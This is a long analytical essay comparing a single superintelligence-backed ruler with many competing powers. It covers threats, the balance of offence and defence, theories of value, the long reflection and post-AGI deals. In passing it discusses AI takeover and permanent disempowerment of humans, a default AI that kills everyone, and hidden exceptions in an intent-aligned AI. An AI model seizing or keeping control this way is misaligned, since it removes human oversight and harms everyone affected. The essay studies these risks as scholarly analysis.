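Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* describes an *evolutionary future*, in which competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. Assadi suggests this happened with farming. Early farmers were hungrier and sicker than hunter-gatherers, but they got more food from each piece of land, so they outnumbered hunter-gatherers when the two fought over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers had to move, die or take up farming. Digital minds could change much faster, because they could copy and modify themselves. In an extreme case that Assadi takes from Bostrom, they might stop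 being conscious if consciousness didn't help them at work.

The modern world may not seem to fit this account. Many countries, for instance, restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and they could probably compete better with more of it. Assadi argues that competition may be unusually weak at the moment, because most people live well above subsistence and technology changes too quickly for selection to weed out inefficient customs. Neither condition has to last. If there is a limit to how much wealth people can get from a fixed amount of resources, population growth could eventually return everyone to subsistence. And if technology stops changing, selection will have time to weed out those customs.

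He identifies three things that could stop an evolutionary future. A world government could ban practices that people dislike but that help them compete. Strong coordination between many powers could do the same by agreement. Or defence could be so much easier than attack that each group could ignore its rivals. If an evolutionary future is inevitable when all three are missing, its probability is at least

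$$P(\text{no government}) \times P(\text{no coordination}) \times P(\text{no defensive advantage})$$

where each probability after the first assumes that the earlier safeguards are missing. If each is 50 per cent, the result is 12.5 per cent. To bring it below 1 per cent, one would have to be almost 80 per cent confident in each safeguard. Assadi doesn't defend particular numbers, but he thinks it would be a serious mistake to rule an evolutionary future out.

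A world government helps only if it lasts and wants to help. Assadi points out that if it ruled for a million years and then broke up, most of the future would still be left to competition. He also warns that moving towards world government raises the risk of global tyranny, and that coordination between many powers may be more promising. Bostrom accepts that a singleton concentrates risk in one actor. When a single country stagnates or adopts a ruinous economic system, others can overtake it, but nobody can overtake a singleton. Competition can therefore remove bad governments, even though it can also wear away good values.

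### Races and threats

Powers might also compete in ways that waste resources without changing what anyone values. If two rivals each fear the other will claim the stars first, they may burn much of the energy in the first galaxies they reach to launch faster probes, though neither gains much if both do it. A single controller could wait, since he would lose only a tiny fraction of the galaxies within reach even after a long delay.

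Threats could be worse. Someone making a threat promises to make the world worse by another party's standards unless that party gives in, whereas someone proposing a trade offers something the other party wants. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to torture billions of them to extort resources from someone who does. Whether or not the victim gives in, they will probably wish the person making the threat had never existed.

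Even rare threats can ruin a future if the same resources can produce more suffering than happiness. Suppose people use 99 per cent of all resources for good things and 1 per cent to carry out threats. If each unit used for threats does 100 times as much harm as each unit used for good things does good, the total is $0.99 - 0.01 \times 100 = -0.01$, slightly worse than an empty universe. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that people with the right values may be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat. They admit that they haven't studied the subject deeply, and researchers rarely discuss it in public for fear of inspiring threats.

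A sole ruler faces no such threats because nobody else has the means to carry them out. A cruel ruler may still make people suffer, but he doesn't need to torture anyone to win a negotiation. On a moral view that gives great weight to avoiding suffering, the absence of these threats is an advantage of having one ruler. Forethought's models of moral diversity include such threats only as the chance that a destroyer might extort concessions.

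### Whether many superintelligences could coexist

Some optimists about secure power argue that sharing superintelligence widely would fail before anyone could trade. A rifle gives each owner a fixed amount of power, but an AI that can design better AI and new weapons could turn a small advantage into a decisive one. Whoever uses it most aggressively may then win, so sharing could leave the most ruthless person in sole control.

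If each holder of superintelligent AI has a one-in-a-million chance per year of launching an unstoppable attack, a hundred holders would launch one about every 10,000 years, and eight billion would launch about 8,000 a year. To prevent these attacks, someone would have to monitor every laboratory and data centre, including small ones underground or in space. Whoever did this could use the same system to control everyone else. Mutual deterrence might work for a while, as it has with nuclear weapons, but new inventions could undermine it, and over a long enough period someone will attack by mistake.

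The argument has gaps. It compares one ruler who has already won with many powers that are still competing, but a world that starts with several powers can only get a single ruler through a struggle, which may select for cruelty. Also, many people could perhaps share the monitoring system if it used encryption and AIs that anyone could inspect and that answered only questions about security.

The number of people whose values count can differ from the number who have their own weapons. In Forethought's model, $N$ is the number of people who decide how to use resources. A million people could each direct a share of the galaxies while a single system, which none of them controls alone, stops attacks. This would keep most of the benefits of moral diversity and avoid most of the danger of proliferation. The difficulty is ensuring that nobody takes over the system, which depends on whether people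 can enforce agreements with each other.

### The facts that would decide

Much therefore depends on whether attack or defence is easier, and on whether powers can bind themselves to keep their promises.

| | Powers can enforce agreements | Powers can't enforce agreements |
|---|---|---|
| **Defence is easier** | They keep their own territory, trade, and fund what they all value | They keep what they hold, but may race for unclaimed space and fund little together |
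| **Attack is easier** | They survive if they agree to limit and monitor weapons | One probably conquers the rest, or competition erodes what they value |

The case for one ruler over many is strongest when attack is easier than defence and agreements don't hold, because many powers would then fight until one won. It is weakest when defence is easier and agreements do hold, since many powers could then trade safely.

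Nobody knows whether technology will favour attack or defence. The people of the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean kept their way of life while farmers took over the continents, because for a long time nobody could reach them. The expansion of the universe will eventually protect separate groups of galaxies in the same way, by putting them out of each other's reach. But on Earth, Assadi notes, a country that could suddenly block nuclear missiles might be able to conquer the world even if it was no richer than its rivals. Attack could well be easier than defence during the few decades that matter most, then harder for billions of years afterwards. In that case, many powers would have to survive those decades together to reach the safer period.

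Agreements between rational parties fail mainly because the parties can't prove what they know or can't guarantee what they will do. Suppose two countries agree that one of them would have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war over disputed land. They could avoid the war by dividing the land 60 to 40, but the stronger country would then be even stronger and might come back for the rest. To guard against this, both could deposit large sums that they would lose if they broke the treaty. They might even build "treaty bots", robots that enforce the deal without taking further orders from either side.

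Each country would have to be sure that the other hadn't tampered with the robots. In 2015 the Underhanded C Contest, a competition to write harmful code that looks innocent, asked entrants to subvert a program for checking nuclear disarmament. The winning program let an object with very little nuclear material pass as a real warhead, so a country could have got credit for dismantling weapons it still had. Superintelligence would make inspectors better at finding such tricks and cheats better at hiding them. Some people expect advanced AI systems to trust each other by sharing their code. Assadi doubts that this would work for systems like today's neural networks, whose inner workings may be almost as hard for them to read as our brains are for us.

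Better ways of making commitments would also make threats more believable. A power that could bind itself to share a galaxy could bind itself just as firmly to torture prisoners if a rival refused its demands. If there were many powers, they would need a legal system that enforced trades but not threats, and MacAskill and Moorhouse aren't sure that all of them would accept one. Those who expected to gain from threats would have a reason to refuse.

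## How good or bad the reachable futures would be

Whether one ruler would be worse than many depends partly on how good their futures would be, which depends on the moral standard behind $V$. If the general made his own galaxy comfortable and left the rest of the universe empty, people might disagree about whether this was a triumph or a waste of nearly everything.

### What a controller would have to want

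The cosmos could stay empty or nearly unused if the ruler's preferences can be fully satisfied with limited resources, or if the ruler leaves distant galaxies alone on principle. MacAskill (2025) notes in *Better Futures* that some environmentalists, and some people who care most about suffering, might want most of the reachable universe to stay a nature reserve forever. A controller who wanted this would also have to stop anyone else from settling it.

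A controller who preserves one culture unchanged must value its way of life more than anything its members might learn. A religious ruler could fix the laws, the rituals and the rules of marriage for a million years. Life under them might be pleasant, but any moral mistake present at the start would last as long as the culture did. Most people since the invention of farming have lived in societies with slavery, the subjugation of women or brutal punishments, and often even the victims didn't see that these were wrong.

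A vain ruler with a little goodwill might give his subjects a very comfortable life, as the optimists about secure power expect. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that an AI in control could give humans a similar life. Factory-farmed animals suffer because farmers want something from them, but a mature superintelligence would have no use for humans and so no reason to keep them in harmful conditions. It could look after them with a small share of its resources. But an AI that cared nothing for humans would have no reason to spend even that much.

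An actor would fill the universe with one thing only if they had a linear preference for something simple, such as monuments, copies of themselves or a single blissful experience. Most people would think a universe of monuments worthless, because nobody would live in it. A universe filled with repetitions of one blissful experience is harder to judge, because a hedonist might consider it the best possible future.

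A controller would deliberately cause suffering on a large scale only if he wanted more of it as his resources grew, perhaps because his creed demanded that he punish ever more sinners. Suffering can also be a by-product of other aims. Tomasik (2014), in *How Likely Is a Far-Future Utopia?*, discusses the potential for immense suffering if digital minds can feel. A ruler who ran trillions of such minds as factory software could cause this suffering without wishing them any harm.

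A *near-best future* achieves most of the value of the best feasible future. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* defines the best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. It calls a future "mostly-great" if it has at least half of that value and "near-best" if it has at least 90 per cent, but its argument is mainly about the lower threshold. A controller could aim for a near-best future if he wanted whatever is good and was willing to find out what that is. He might also reach one by letting wiser people decide.

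### Dystopias that people hate and dystopias that they want

Ord divides lasting dystopias by who wants them. In some, nobody wants the world they live in, but nobody can change it alone. In others, a few people enforce a world that the rest hate. In still others, most people want the world they have because they are mistaken about what they are missing.

Competition is the usual explanation for a world that nobody wants, and a single controller could stop the competition. But he could also create such a world by accident. Suppose the general orders his machines to protect his laws forever, and then dies. A thousand years later, even his heirs might hate the laws, but the machines would still enforce them.

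People who fear dictatorship mostly fear being ruled against their will. A ruler with superintelligent AI could make his rule wanted by redesigning his subjects to love him. Whether this would improve matters depends on what makes a life go well. If a good life consists in getting what you want, the redesigned subjects are much better off. If it consists in pleasant experience (hedonism), they are better off only if they feel happier. If it also requires things like knowledge and real friendship (an objective list view), they may have gained little, since somebody else chose what they would love.

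A wanted dystopia is also hard to recognise from the inside. Suppose a billion citizens live freely and happily, served by a trillion digital minds that they own like any other software. If those minds' lives matter and could have been much better, the society has wasted most of its opportunities, even though no citizen has any complaint.

### Why near-best futures might be rare

Yudkowsky's claim that value is fragile is about this kind of loss. He imagines a mind that knows exactly which feelings people enjoy most but doesn't care whether the feelings are about anything real. It would feel that it had made a discovery, found a perfect lover and helped a friend, without doing any of these things. Another mind might share every human value except the value of conscious experience. It would make real discoveries, but nobody would be there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky claims that there is more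 than one value whose omission could be this bad, not that every omission would be.

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a future could lose most of its value even if it were free, rich and peaceful. They describe a *common-sense utopia* in which, at any time, a hundred billion people live wonderfully happy lives. People can do almost anything that doesn't harm others, and there is very little suffering, even among animals and digital minds.

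A single mistake could still be enormous. The society might give digital minds too few rights, or give them the vote and lose whatever is distinctive about human values when they outnumber everyone else. Often no option is safe on every reasonable moral view. For example, the society might fill space with very happy but very short lives. This could be excellent on the *total view*, which adds up everyone's wellbeing, but worse than creating no lives at all on a *critical-level view*, which counts a life as good only if its wellbeing exceeds some positive level.

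MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the problem by treating value as a product. Suppose that five independent matters, such as happiness, freedom, diversity, population and the treatment of digital minds, each get a score between 0 and 1. Then

$$V = x_1 x_2 x_3 x_4 x_5$$

If a future's value is the product of five scores, and each score is half of its maximum, the future has $0.5^5$, or about 3 per cent, of the possible value. If each score is instead random and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the expected value is also about 3 per cent, and only one future in a thousand gets more than 48 per cent. A comparable case is a person with a good job, good friends and severe chronic pain, whose life may be much worse than a list of its parts suggests.

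The model's results depend heavily on multiplying the five scores. With random scores, only about one future in 1,300 has more than half of the maximum value. If value were the average of the scores instead, half of all futures would. Chronic pain may ruin a life because it spoils everything else, but it's less clear that a shortage of diversity would spoil happiness in the same way.

The assumption that the five scores are independent also matters, and it is doubtful when one actor decides everything. A ruler who thinks carefully about digital minds will probably think carefully about population as well. If the five scores were always equal, the expected value would be about 17 per cent of the maximum, and the chance of getting more than half the maximum would be 13 per cent. Single control could therefore make both very good and very bad results more common, even if the average score on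 each matter stayed the same.

The other argument for a narrow target concerns resources. The affectable universe contains about 20 billion galaxies, so if all are equally valuable, a paradise confined to the Milky Way achieves one part in 20 billion of the possible value. Settling every galaxy wouldn't be enough either, because some uses of a galaxy may be far better than others. In one survey, more than half of the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. If human experiences vary that much, minds designed to have good experiences might have ones thousands of times better. However, intensity isn't the same as value, and we can't learn from a survey of memories what other minds could feel.

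Even if good futures are a narrow target, a controller would not necessarily miss it. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, but engineers can build aircraft because they aim for those arrangements. *Alignment to Evil* makes the related point that superintelligence can hit any narrow target, so the outcome depends on which one its makers pick. A narrow target is a problem mainly if the controller aims at something else, or sincerely aims at the good but has the wrong idea of it.

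### Whether value has a limit

MacAskill and Moorhouse measure the value of a future by the gamble it is worth. If a future is exactly as good as a 30 per cent chance of the best feasible future with extinction otherwise, its value is 0.3. Now compare the common-sense utopia, confined to our solar system, with a 0.001 per cent chance of a near-best future and a 99.999 per cent chance of extinction. If value is linear in resources, the gamble is far better. Most people would find this absurd, and the reaction is evidence against linear value. (Someone could think the gamble better and still think it wrong for anyone to take it.)

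One alternative is that value has an upper limit. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that the effect depends on what the limit applies to. If it applies to the whole universe, which may be vastly larger than the part we can see, there are probably many other civilisations already. Humanity could then change the total value only slightly, and because any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough stretch, value would still be approximately linear across every choice a controller could make.

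The limit could instead apply to the difference that humanity makes. It then matters how goods and bads combine. Suppose total good and total bad each have their own limit on how much they can count, and we subtract the bad from the good after applying those limits. If the common-sense utopia counts as mostly-great, the first star system's worth of happiness takes us halfway to the limit on good, and the first star system's worth of misery takes us just as far towards the limit on bad. A civilisation spread over all $10^{22}$ stars within reach would then lose half of its value if one of them were a place of misery. This is like objecting to the present economy because it spends four millionths of a cent, out of the world's wealth of about \$400 trillion, on something bad.

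If we subtract the bads from the goods before applying the limit, many futures count as nearly perfect. But if a million galaxies of misery exactly balanced some larger number of happy ones, adding a single happy solar system would raise the future from no better than extinction to mostly great. MacAskill and Moorhouse find that implausible, and conclude that few reasonable views imply that a great future is easy to achieve.

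The conclusion is weaker than it may seem. The linear view has an absurd consequence too, so we have to choose which absurdity to accept. Also, few of the listed formulas are easy to satisfy, but that doesn't make the easy ones unlikely to be true.

Value might also grow without limit but more and more slowly. If it grew with the square root of the resources used well, a perfect Milky Way would have about 0.0007 per cent of the value of a perfect affectable universe. If it grew with the logarithm of the number of stars, the Milky Way alone would have about 53 per cent, and the target would be easy to hit. MacAskill and Moorhouse mostly set such views aside because they think these share the problems of both linear and bounded views. A reader who finds the logarithm plausible has much less reason to worry about a ruler who stays within the Milky Way.

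A pluralist might instead object that a galaxy of scholars and a galaxy of explorers can both be excellent without one being, say, 80 per cent as good as the other. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that we can rank any two futures, but acknowledge that this is a substantial assumption. Their argument about the best use of a galaxy also requires each region's value to be independent of what exists elsewhere. Someone who values variety will reject this, because they think a thousandth copy of the best galaxy adds less than the first galaxy of another kind. But variety helps only if the controller wants it. If the general filled every galaxy with the same monuments, a pluralist would be disappointed too.

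### The same futures under three theories

Three futures show how far the ranking can change. In the first, nobody exists. In the second, a vain ruler keeps his subjects comfortable across one galaxy. In the third, people flourish in all 20 billion galaxies. Suppose that in both inhabited futures a millionth of all resources goes to lives of severe suffering, and that a unit of resources spent on suffering does as much harm as a unit spent on flourishing does good.

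On the total view, a future's value is the good in it minus the bad. On the bounded view, its value is $x/(x+0.1)$, where $x$ is that same difference measured in galaxies, so the value never exceeds 1. The suffering-first view counts only the suffering.

| Future | Total view (best possible = 1) | Bounded view (limit = 1) | Suffering first (galaxies' worth of suffering) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty cosmos | 0 | 0 | 0 |
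| Comfortable subjects in one galaxy | 0.00000000005 | 0.91 | −0.000001 |
| Flourishing in 20 billion galaxies | 1.00 | 1.00 | −20,000 |

On the total view, the vain ruler's galaxy is hardly better than the empty cosmos, but on the bounded view it is nearly as good as the third future. On the suffering-first view, the order reverses, and the empty cosmos is best.

Suppose the general can choose between his comfortable galaxy for certain and a gamble that yields either the third future or an empty cosmos. On the total view, he should prefer the gamble if the chance of the third future is above 1 in 20 billion. On the bounded view, that chance would have to exceed 91 per cent. On the suffering-first view, he should prefer the gamble only if the chance is below 1 in 20 billion, because he would then almost certainly get the empty cosmos.

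People who accept a limit can still disagree about how to apply it. If they apply it to good and bad separately, the third future scores about 0.000005 and the comfortable galaxy still scores 0.91, so the vain ruler produces the best future of the three.

Few people hold the suffering-first view in such a pure form. In unpublished work, MacAskill estimates that suffering should count for perhaps four to ten times as much as happiness. At ten to one, the third future would be worse than an empty cosmos only if more than about 9 per cent of resources went to suffering. A controller who tortured a few thousand enemies for ever would do something horrible to them, but would use a far smaller share of resources than that.

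There is no neutral way to put the theories' scores on one scale, which is a problem for someone who is unsure which theory is right and wants to average them. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine giving equal weight to one unbounded view, on which the common-sense utopia scores 0.0001, and two bounded views, on which it scores 0.8. The average is about 0.53. Averaging this way treats the gap between extinction and the best feasible future as equally important on all three views. But in about the 1920s, astronomers learned that the affectable universe was over a billion times larger than people had thought. By this method, anyone choosing between two projects of known size should have responded by giving the unbounded view a billionth of its previous weight, which seems wrong.

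The other example compares a safe option with an ambitious one. The safe option has a 5 per cent chance of a near-best future, a 90 per cent chance of the common-sense utopia and a 5 per cent chance of extinction. The ambitious option has a 70 per cent chance of a near-best future, a 20 per cent chance of extinction and a 10 per cent chance of dystopia. If we treat the gap in value between extinction and the best feasible future as the same size for all the moral views, the safe option is much better, and the ambitious one is worse than certain extinction. If we instead match the views in pairs, according to what they seem to agree about, the ambitious option looks far better. Even a controller who sincerely wanted to respect moral uncertainty would have to choose how to compare the views.

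### Published estimates

MacAskill puts the chance that humanity survives this century without permanent disempowerment at above 80 per cent. If it does, he expects the future to have less than 10 per cent of the value of the best feasible one. If those figures were exact, guaranteeing survival would add $0.2 \times 0.1 = 2$ per cent of the best feasible value, while making every surviving future as good as possible would add $0.8 \times 0.9 = 72$ per cent. He admits that improving surviving futures may be much harder. A commenter on *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival* thinks that people will probably get a nearly optimal future if they solve alignment, and that everyone will die if they don't.

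An AI alignment researcher published more detailed odds in 2022. He argued that a great future requires superintelligence, because minds like ours would use the universe badly without it. But he thought superintelligence was far from sufficient, because people could aim it at the wrong things. He expects that, by default, people will build an AI that kills everyone and turns the reachable universe into something boring and worthless. He would prefer most aliens to such an AI, since evolution might have given them some values that overlap with ours.

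He sorted outcomes into seven classes. The table shows his odds, converted to percentages, for an imaginary case in which humanity never builds superintelligence. The first column of figures includes the possibility that aliens or their AI take over, which he thinks would happen 80 per cent of the time, and the second assumes they never do.

| Class of outcome | Takeover by aliens possible | No takeover |
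|---|---|---|
| Strong utopia: at least 95% of potential value | 3% | 14% |
| Weak utopia: less, but at least as good as filling the reachable universe with glorious human civilisations | 15% | 68% |
| Pretty good: at least as good as filling it with lives like that of a fairly happy person in 2022 | 21% | 3% |
| Conscious "meh": worse than that, no worse than an empty universe, with much conscious experience | 15% | 7% |
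| Unconscious "meh": the same, with little or no conscious experience | 42% | 7% |
| Weak dystopia: worse than an empty universe | 3% | 1% |
| Strong dystopia: about as bad as physically possible | under 0.5% | under 0.5% |

He calls these numbers rough and unstable. They don't cover a dictator with an obedient superintelligence, but two of his reasons are relevant to that case. He is hopeful about humans partly because groups who dislike their society could leave and start a different one elsewhere in space. Without that freedom, he sees a big chance that civilisation falls into a bad state and stays there. He also expects the worst societies to spread less, because suppressing debate tends to cripple science. A ruler with superintelligent AI could forbid people to leave, and could suppress debate and still have excellent science.

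Some readers didn't know which standard of value to use when giving their own odds, and were told to use whatever they considered good. One said that his answer depended mostly on where value levels off. His forecast of events stayed the same, but if something like an unbounded total view was right, he gave a strong utopia less than a 1 per cent chance in any scenario. If $10^{20}$ barely conscious humans on heroin for a million years would yield 95 per cent of the maximum value, he gave it more than a 10 per cent chance, even if people built superintelligence in the default way.

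Estimates of how good a sole ruler's future would be can differ widely because they measure different things, as the vain ruler's comfortable galaxy shows. Someone comparing it with life today would call it a very good future, and one optimist about secure power, who gives a sole ruler a 90 to 99 per cent chance of a good or very good future, might count it as a success. In the 2022 classes it is only a conscious "meh", because almost all of the reachable universe is empty. It is worth nothing in Forethought's model of moral diversity, which leaves out anything so small. Under one set of assumptions in that model, a lone ruler can expect to achieve 0.01 per cent of the possible value. The optimist's figure is the probability that the future passes a threshold, while the 0.01 per cent is an average share of the maximum value. Both could be right if nearly every ruler would be kind to the people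 around him but hardly any would do much good with distant galaxies.

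## Whether a controller could leave the future open

A ruler who would be kind to the people around him but has no good use for distant galaxies doesn't have to decide what happens to those galaxies. He could leave the decision to other people or to a later century. In the earlier notation, he would choose a course of action $a$ under which $P(f \mid a)$ stays spread over many different futures $f$.

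### Ways of not choosing

One AI alignment researcher thinks a small group may have to use its AI to stop everyone else from destroying the world, and should then pass the larger questions to some process that lets people's moral views keep developing. He thinks fixing our morals forever would be just as bad as if the Romans had fixed theirs, which we would consider a tragedy. He argues that if the group does its job properly, it shouldn't matter which group it was.

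The *long reflection* is a more specific plan. Ord wants humanity first to make its own destruction very unlikely, then to take its time to work out what it wants, and only then to do anything irreversible. The reference entry *Long reflection* lists suggested lengths from centuries to millions of years. MacAskill has imagined ten billion people debating for 10,000 years. According to *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, an essay critical of the plan, he favours fairly free migration, because people show which societies they prefer by moving to them. But he would stop any one culture from becoming strong enough to conquer the rest, and would have people wait many centuries before settling other stars.

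Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) treats the long reflection as one kind of viatopia, a state of society that is on track for a near-best future, whatever that future turns out to be. A teenager who doesn't know what to do with her life can still see that a good education will keep her options open. Similarly, a society that doesn't yet know what future it wants could seek wealth, safety from catastrophe and debates in which better arguments tend to win.

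The general could also give his power to a larger body. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers who should run the first AGI project in case it grows into a world government, and favours a coalition of democracies with fixed, weighted votes. With one vote per person, a country could win control by creating digital citizens, and with one vote per country, each of about a hundred small countries would have at least a hundred times as much voting power per person as the United States. The coalition would leave out most of humanity, and those people may object. But going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people multiplies the number of people with a say by a hundred million, and including everyone else would multiply it by only another 80.

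Finally, the controller could make his laws expire. Thomas Jefferson thought every constitution should lapse after 19 years, because he believed the earth belongs to the living. The countries that founded Intelsat, the first global satellite network, began with interim agreements and started negotiating permanent ones five years later. This approach helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. Forethought suggests that laws about space or the rights of AIs could end after 20 years, or after computers had done a certain amount of thinking.

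| Proposal | What stays undecided | What the controller fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Stop other dangerous AI, then hand over | Nearly everything about the society that follows | The process that takes over |
| Long reflection | What is good and how to use space | A ban on irreversible acts until it ends |
| Viatopia | The final destination | Institutions that nobody can easily overturn |
| Wider body | All later policy | The members and their votes |
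| Expiring laws | Whether each law continues | The date and the rules for renewal |

### Why openness is also a choice

Every row of the table has something in the last column, and critics of the long reflection think much more belongs there than its supporters admit. Felix Stocker (2020), in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, points out that ending the danger of nuclear war might take a world government, and that people might have to enhance their own minds to reflect well. But the reflection is supposed to decide whether to have a world government or enhanced minds.

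In *Long reflection is crazy bad idea*, Robin Hanson (2021) adds that irreversible change is normal. Within a few decades, many small choices about work, family and technology add up to changes that people could undo only with enormous effort. Preventing such changes for centuries would take far more intrusive control than preventing a nuclear war. People would also grow up in a static world of debate, and many would come to see it as the ideal way to live.

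This objection shows that a ruler can't be neutral, but some choices leave far more open than others. A general who sets up an assembly leaves many futures possible, even though he chose the assembly, whereas filling the galaxy with monuments would leave only one. Whether more possible futures are better is a separate question. An open future is a particular problem for people who give priority to preventing suffering, because people who are free to do anything can also torture each other.

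### A hundred-year ban on irreversible acts

Suppose the general announces that nobody may do anything irreversible for a hundred years, and that a world assembly will then decide what to do. He still has to settle at least the following:

1. Which acts are irreversible. Forethought lists events with very lasting effects, such as settling space, designing new kinds of beings and modifying oneself permanently. Having a child or letting a language die out is irreversible too.
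2. Whether people may stop ageing. If he forbids it, nearly everyone now alive will die before the assembly meets. If he allows it, he may create the first immortal people, who could keep their power and opinions for ever.
3. Who chooses the assembly, and whether digital minds, children or animals have any say.
4. How people may influence each other in the meantime. MacAskill would discourage lying and brainwashing, but an AI adviser that a billion people consult could shift their opinions without telling a single lie.
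5. Who enforces the ban, and whether anyone can overrule the enforcer.
6. What happens on the last day if the assembly can't agree.

The last decision could easily matter most. Suppose twenty blocs sit in the assembly, and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of wanting the ban to end. If ending the ban requires every bloc to agree, the chance that it ends is $0.9^{20}$, or about 12 per cent. If *extending* it requires every bloc to agree, the ban is almost certain to end. The blocs' opinions are the same in both cases, so the general would largely determine the result a hundred years in advance by choosing the default. Hanson fears the first rule in particular, because a small group with a veto could make the pause permanent.

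The general could hand some of these questions to the assembly straight away, but he would first have to decide who was in it. Asking which mistakes people could correct later is more useful. The assembly can change its membership or relax a rule about advertising, but it can't bring back the people who died because he banned life extension, so he can't really postpone that decision.

### Whether a ruler would give up power

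The alignment researcher is fairly optimistic that people who had just built a superintelligence would pass their power on. He thinks people competent enough to align one would probably also see why they shouldn't impose their own morals. That may be true of the engineers, but a general who took over their system wouldn't need that competence.

History gives little reason to hope that a controller would give up power voluntarily. The political scientist Milan Svolik counted about 300 authoritarian leaders who lost power by non-constitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Coups removed about two thirds of them, and popular uprisings or pressure to democratise removed about a fifth. His count excludes rulers who left under their own constitutions, so it doesn't measure how many stepped down voluntarily. Archigos, a database of national leaders, records regular exits, but these include rulers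 who reached a term limit or lost a struggle inside their party.

Some rulers have stepped down. Sulla resigned as dictator of Rome after killing thousands of his enemies, and died a private citizen. Augusto Pinochet left the Chilean presidency in 1990 after losing a plebiscite, but he remained head of the army until 1998. British police arrested him in London later that year, which may have convinced other dictators that they should never retire.

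A superintelligence could make the general either more or less likely to give up power. It could protect him after he resigned, so he wouldn't have to stay in office to avoid prison. If there is a limit to how much he wants, he could keep a palace and a few star systems and give up everything else while losing little he values. But Pinochet also left because he had lost a vote and his fellow commanders wouldn't help him ignore it. A general with an army of obedient machines could stay in power without votes or the support of other commanders.

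Immortality has mixed effects too. A mortal ruler has to think about who comes next, and some have used the occasion to restore a monarchy or hold elections. An immortal ruler doesn't have to plan for a successor, but he has much longer to get tired of ruling. If he has a 0.1 per cent chance of resigning each year, he has a 63 per cent chance of resigning within a thousand years, though by then he might have redesigned his subjects to love him and his laws.

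It would also be hard to tell whether the controller had really resigned. He has given up power only if his AI would refuse an order to take it back. With an intent-aligned AI, he would have to change whose orders it follows, and others would need a way to check that he hadn't left himself a secret exception.

### Promises made before anyone has won

If rulers seldom give up power once they have it, they may be more willing to promise a share of it while they could still lose. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) works through a case in which the United States and China both expect that one of them will dominate the other. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. Each cares about the order of magnitude of what it gets, so its satisfaction with $r$ units is $\log_{10} r$.

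If the United States has a probability $p$ of winning, its expected satisfaction without a deal is $4p$. A guaranteed $10^{4p}$ units would be just as good, and for China the figure is $10^{4(1-p)}$. The surplus from a deal is whatever remains after both have received these amounts:

$$S(p) = 10{,}000 - 10^{4p} - 10^{4(1-p)}$$

| Chance that the US wins | Surplus from a deal |
|---|---|
| 50% | 9,800 |
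| 90% | 6,016 |
| 95% | 3,688 |
| 99% | 879 |

At even odds, each side would accept anything over 100 units, so 5,000 each is far more than either needs to agree. Waiting makes the expected surplus smaller. Suppose the odds are even today, but next year's news will raise one side's chance to 90 per cent. Neither knows which side will gain, but both know the surplus will fall from 9,800 to 6,016. Forethought shows that the expected surplus never rises with delay, even when one side starts well ahead, as long as both sides share the same information and update on it rationally.

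The model assumes that both sides agree about $p$, but they would still accept an even split even if each overconfidently put its own chance of winning at 92 per cent. If each put it at 95 per cent, each would demand about 6,310 units, and no deal would be possible.

A more serious problem is that the surplus depends on each side having logarithmic preferences. If their preferences were linear, an even chance of 10,000 units would be worth as much to each side as 5,000 for certain, and the only gain from a deal would be whatever they saved by not fighting. The rulers who most want to fill the universe with their own projects therefore have the least reason to make such a deal.

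The side that pulls ahead would also be tempted to break its promise. Forethought suggests that the two powers could grow in step and each keep a way to disable the other's systems, or jointly build an AI-controlled force that punishes whoever defects. They could also agree on only the next 20 years and then renegotiate. But if both know when the deal expires, they may race to be stronger by that date, a danger for any constitution with a time limit. Forethought is unsure whether such deals could hold, but is more hopeful than not. If each country's AI obeys its leader personally, the two leaders could divide the future between themselves and leave their citizens with nothing.

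People who make deals early also understand little about what they are giving away. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth, and most people quickly sold them for trivial sums. For private deals, Forethought proposes tests of understanding, ways to cancel agreements that were clearly foolish when people made them, and a limit of perhaps 10 per cent on the share of their future resources people can commit.

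Several readers of *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (Forethought and finm, 2026), a summary of the paper, suggested other deals. OscarD worried that two powers in space would threaten each other, and preferred a single superintelligence that both countries would train on Western and Chinese moral texts. Both might accept, since each would presumably expect the superintelligence to end up agreeing with them. But this would deliberately create a singleton, and any mistake in its training would affect everyone. Michael Dickens thought that two powers able to cooperate this well should agree not to build superintelligence until there was broad agreement on how to do it safely. Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed fixing only the general principles of a deal and trusting wiser successors to work out fair terms, which would leave more of the future open but guarantee each side less.

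### What waiting could cost

Even a 10,000-year reflection would lose only about one in two million of the galaxies within range, so lost galaxies are a weak reason to hurry. The burden on the people living through it might be much greater. Stocker doubts that 500 generations would give up new technology for descendants further from them in time than we are from the builders of the pyramids. Anyone who thought the reflection was likely to break down would also have a reason to abandon it first and claim the stars, so expecting it to fail could make it fail.

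The greatest danger is probably that somebody worse takes over in the meantime. Suppose the general would achieve 30 per cent of the possible value by acting now and 60 per cent by acting after a long reflection, while a usurper would achieve nothing. If a usurper has a one-in-a-thousand chance of succeeding each year, waiting is better only if the reflection takes less than about 690 years. A reflection of 10,000 years would be worthwhile only if the yearly chance were below about 1 in 14,000. The general could lower that chance by watching everyone more closely, but this would make his open society harder to distinguish from a dictatorship.

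AI might make the wait much shorter. Stocker cites estimates that all human thinking so far has taken about $10^{36}$ operations, and that a planet-sized computer could do $10^{42}$ every second. If moral philosophy is mostly computation, the reflection might take days. But he objects that somebody would still have to build the computer and decide how it should reason, and could make the same irreversible mistakes while doing so.

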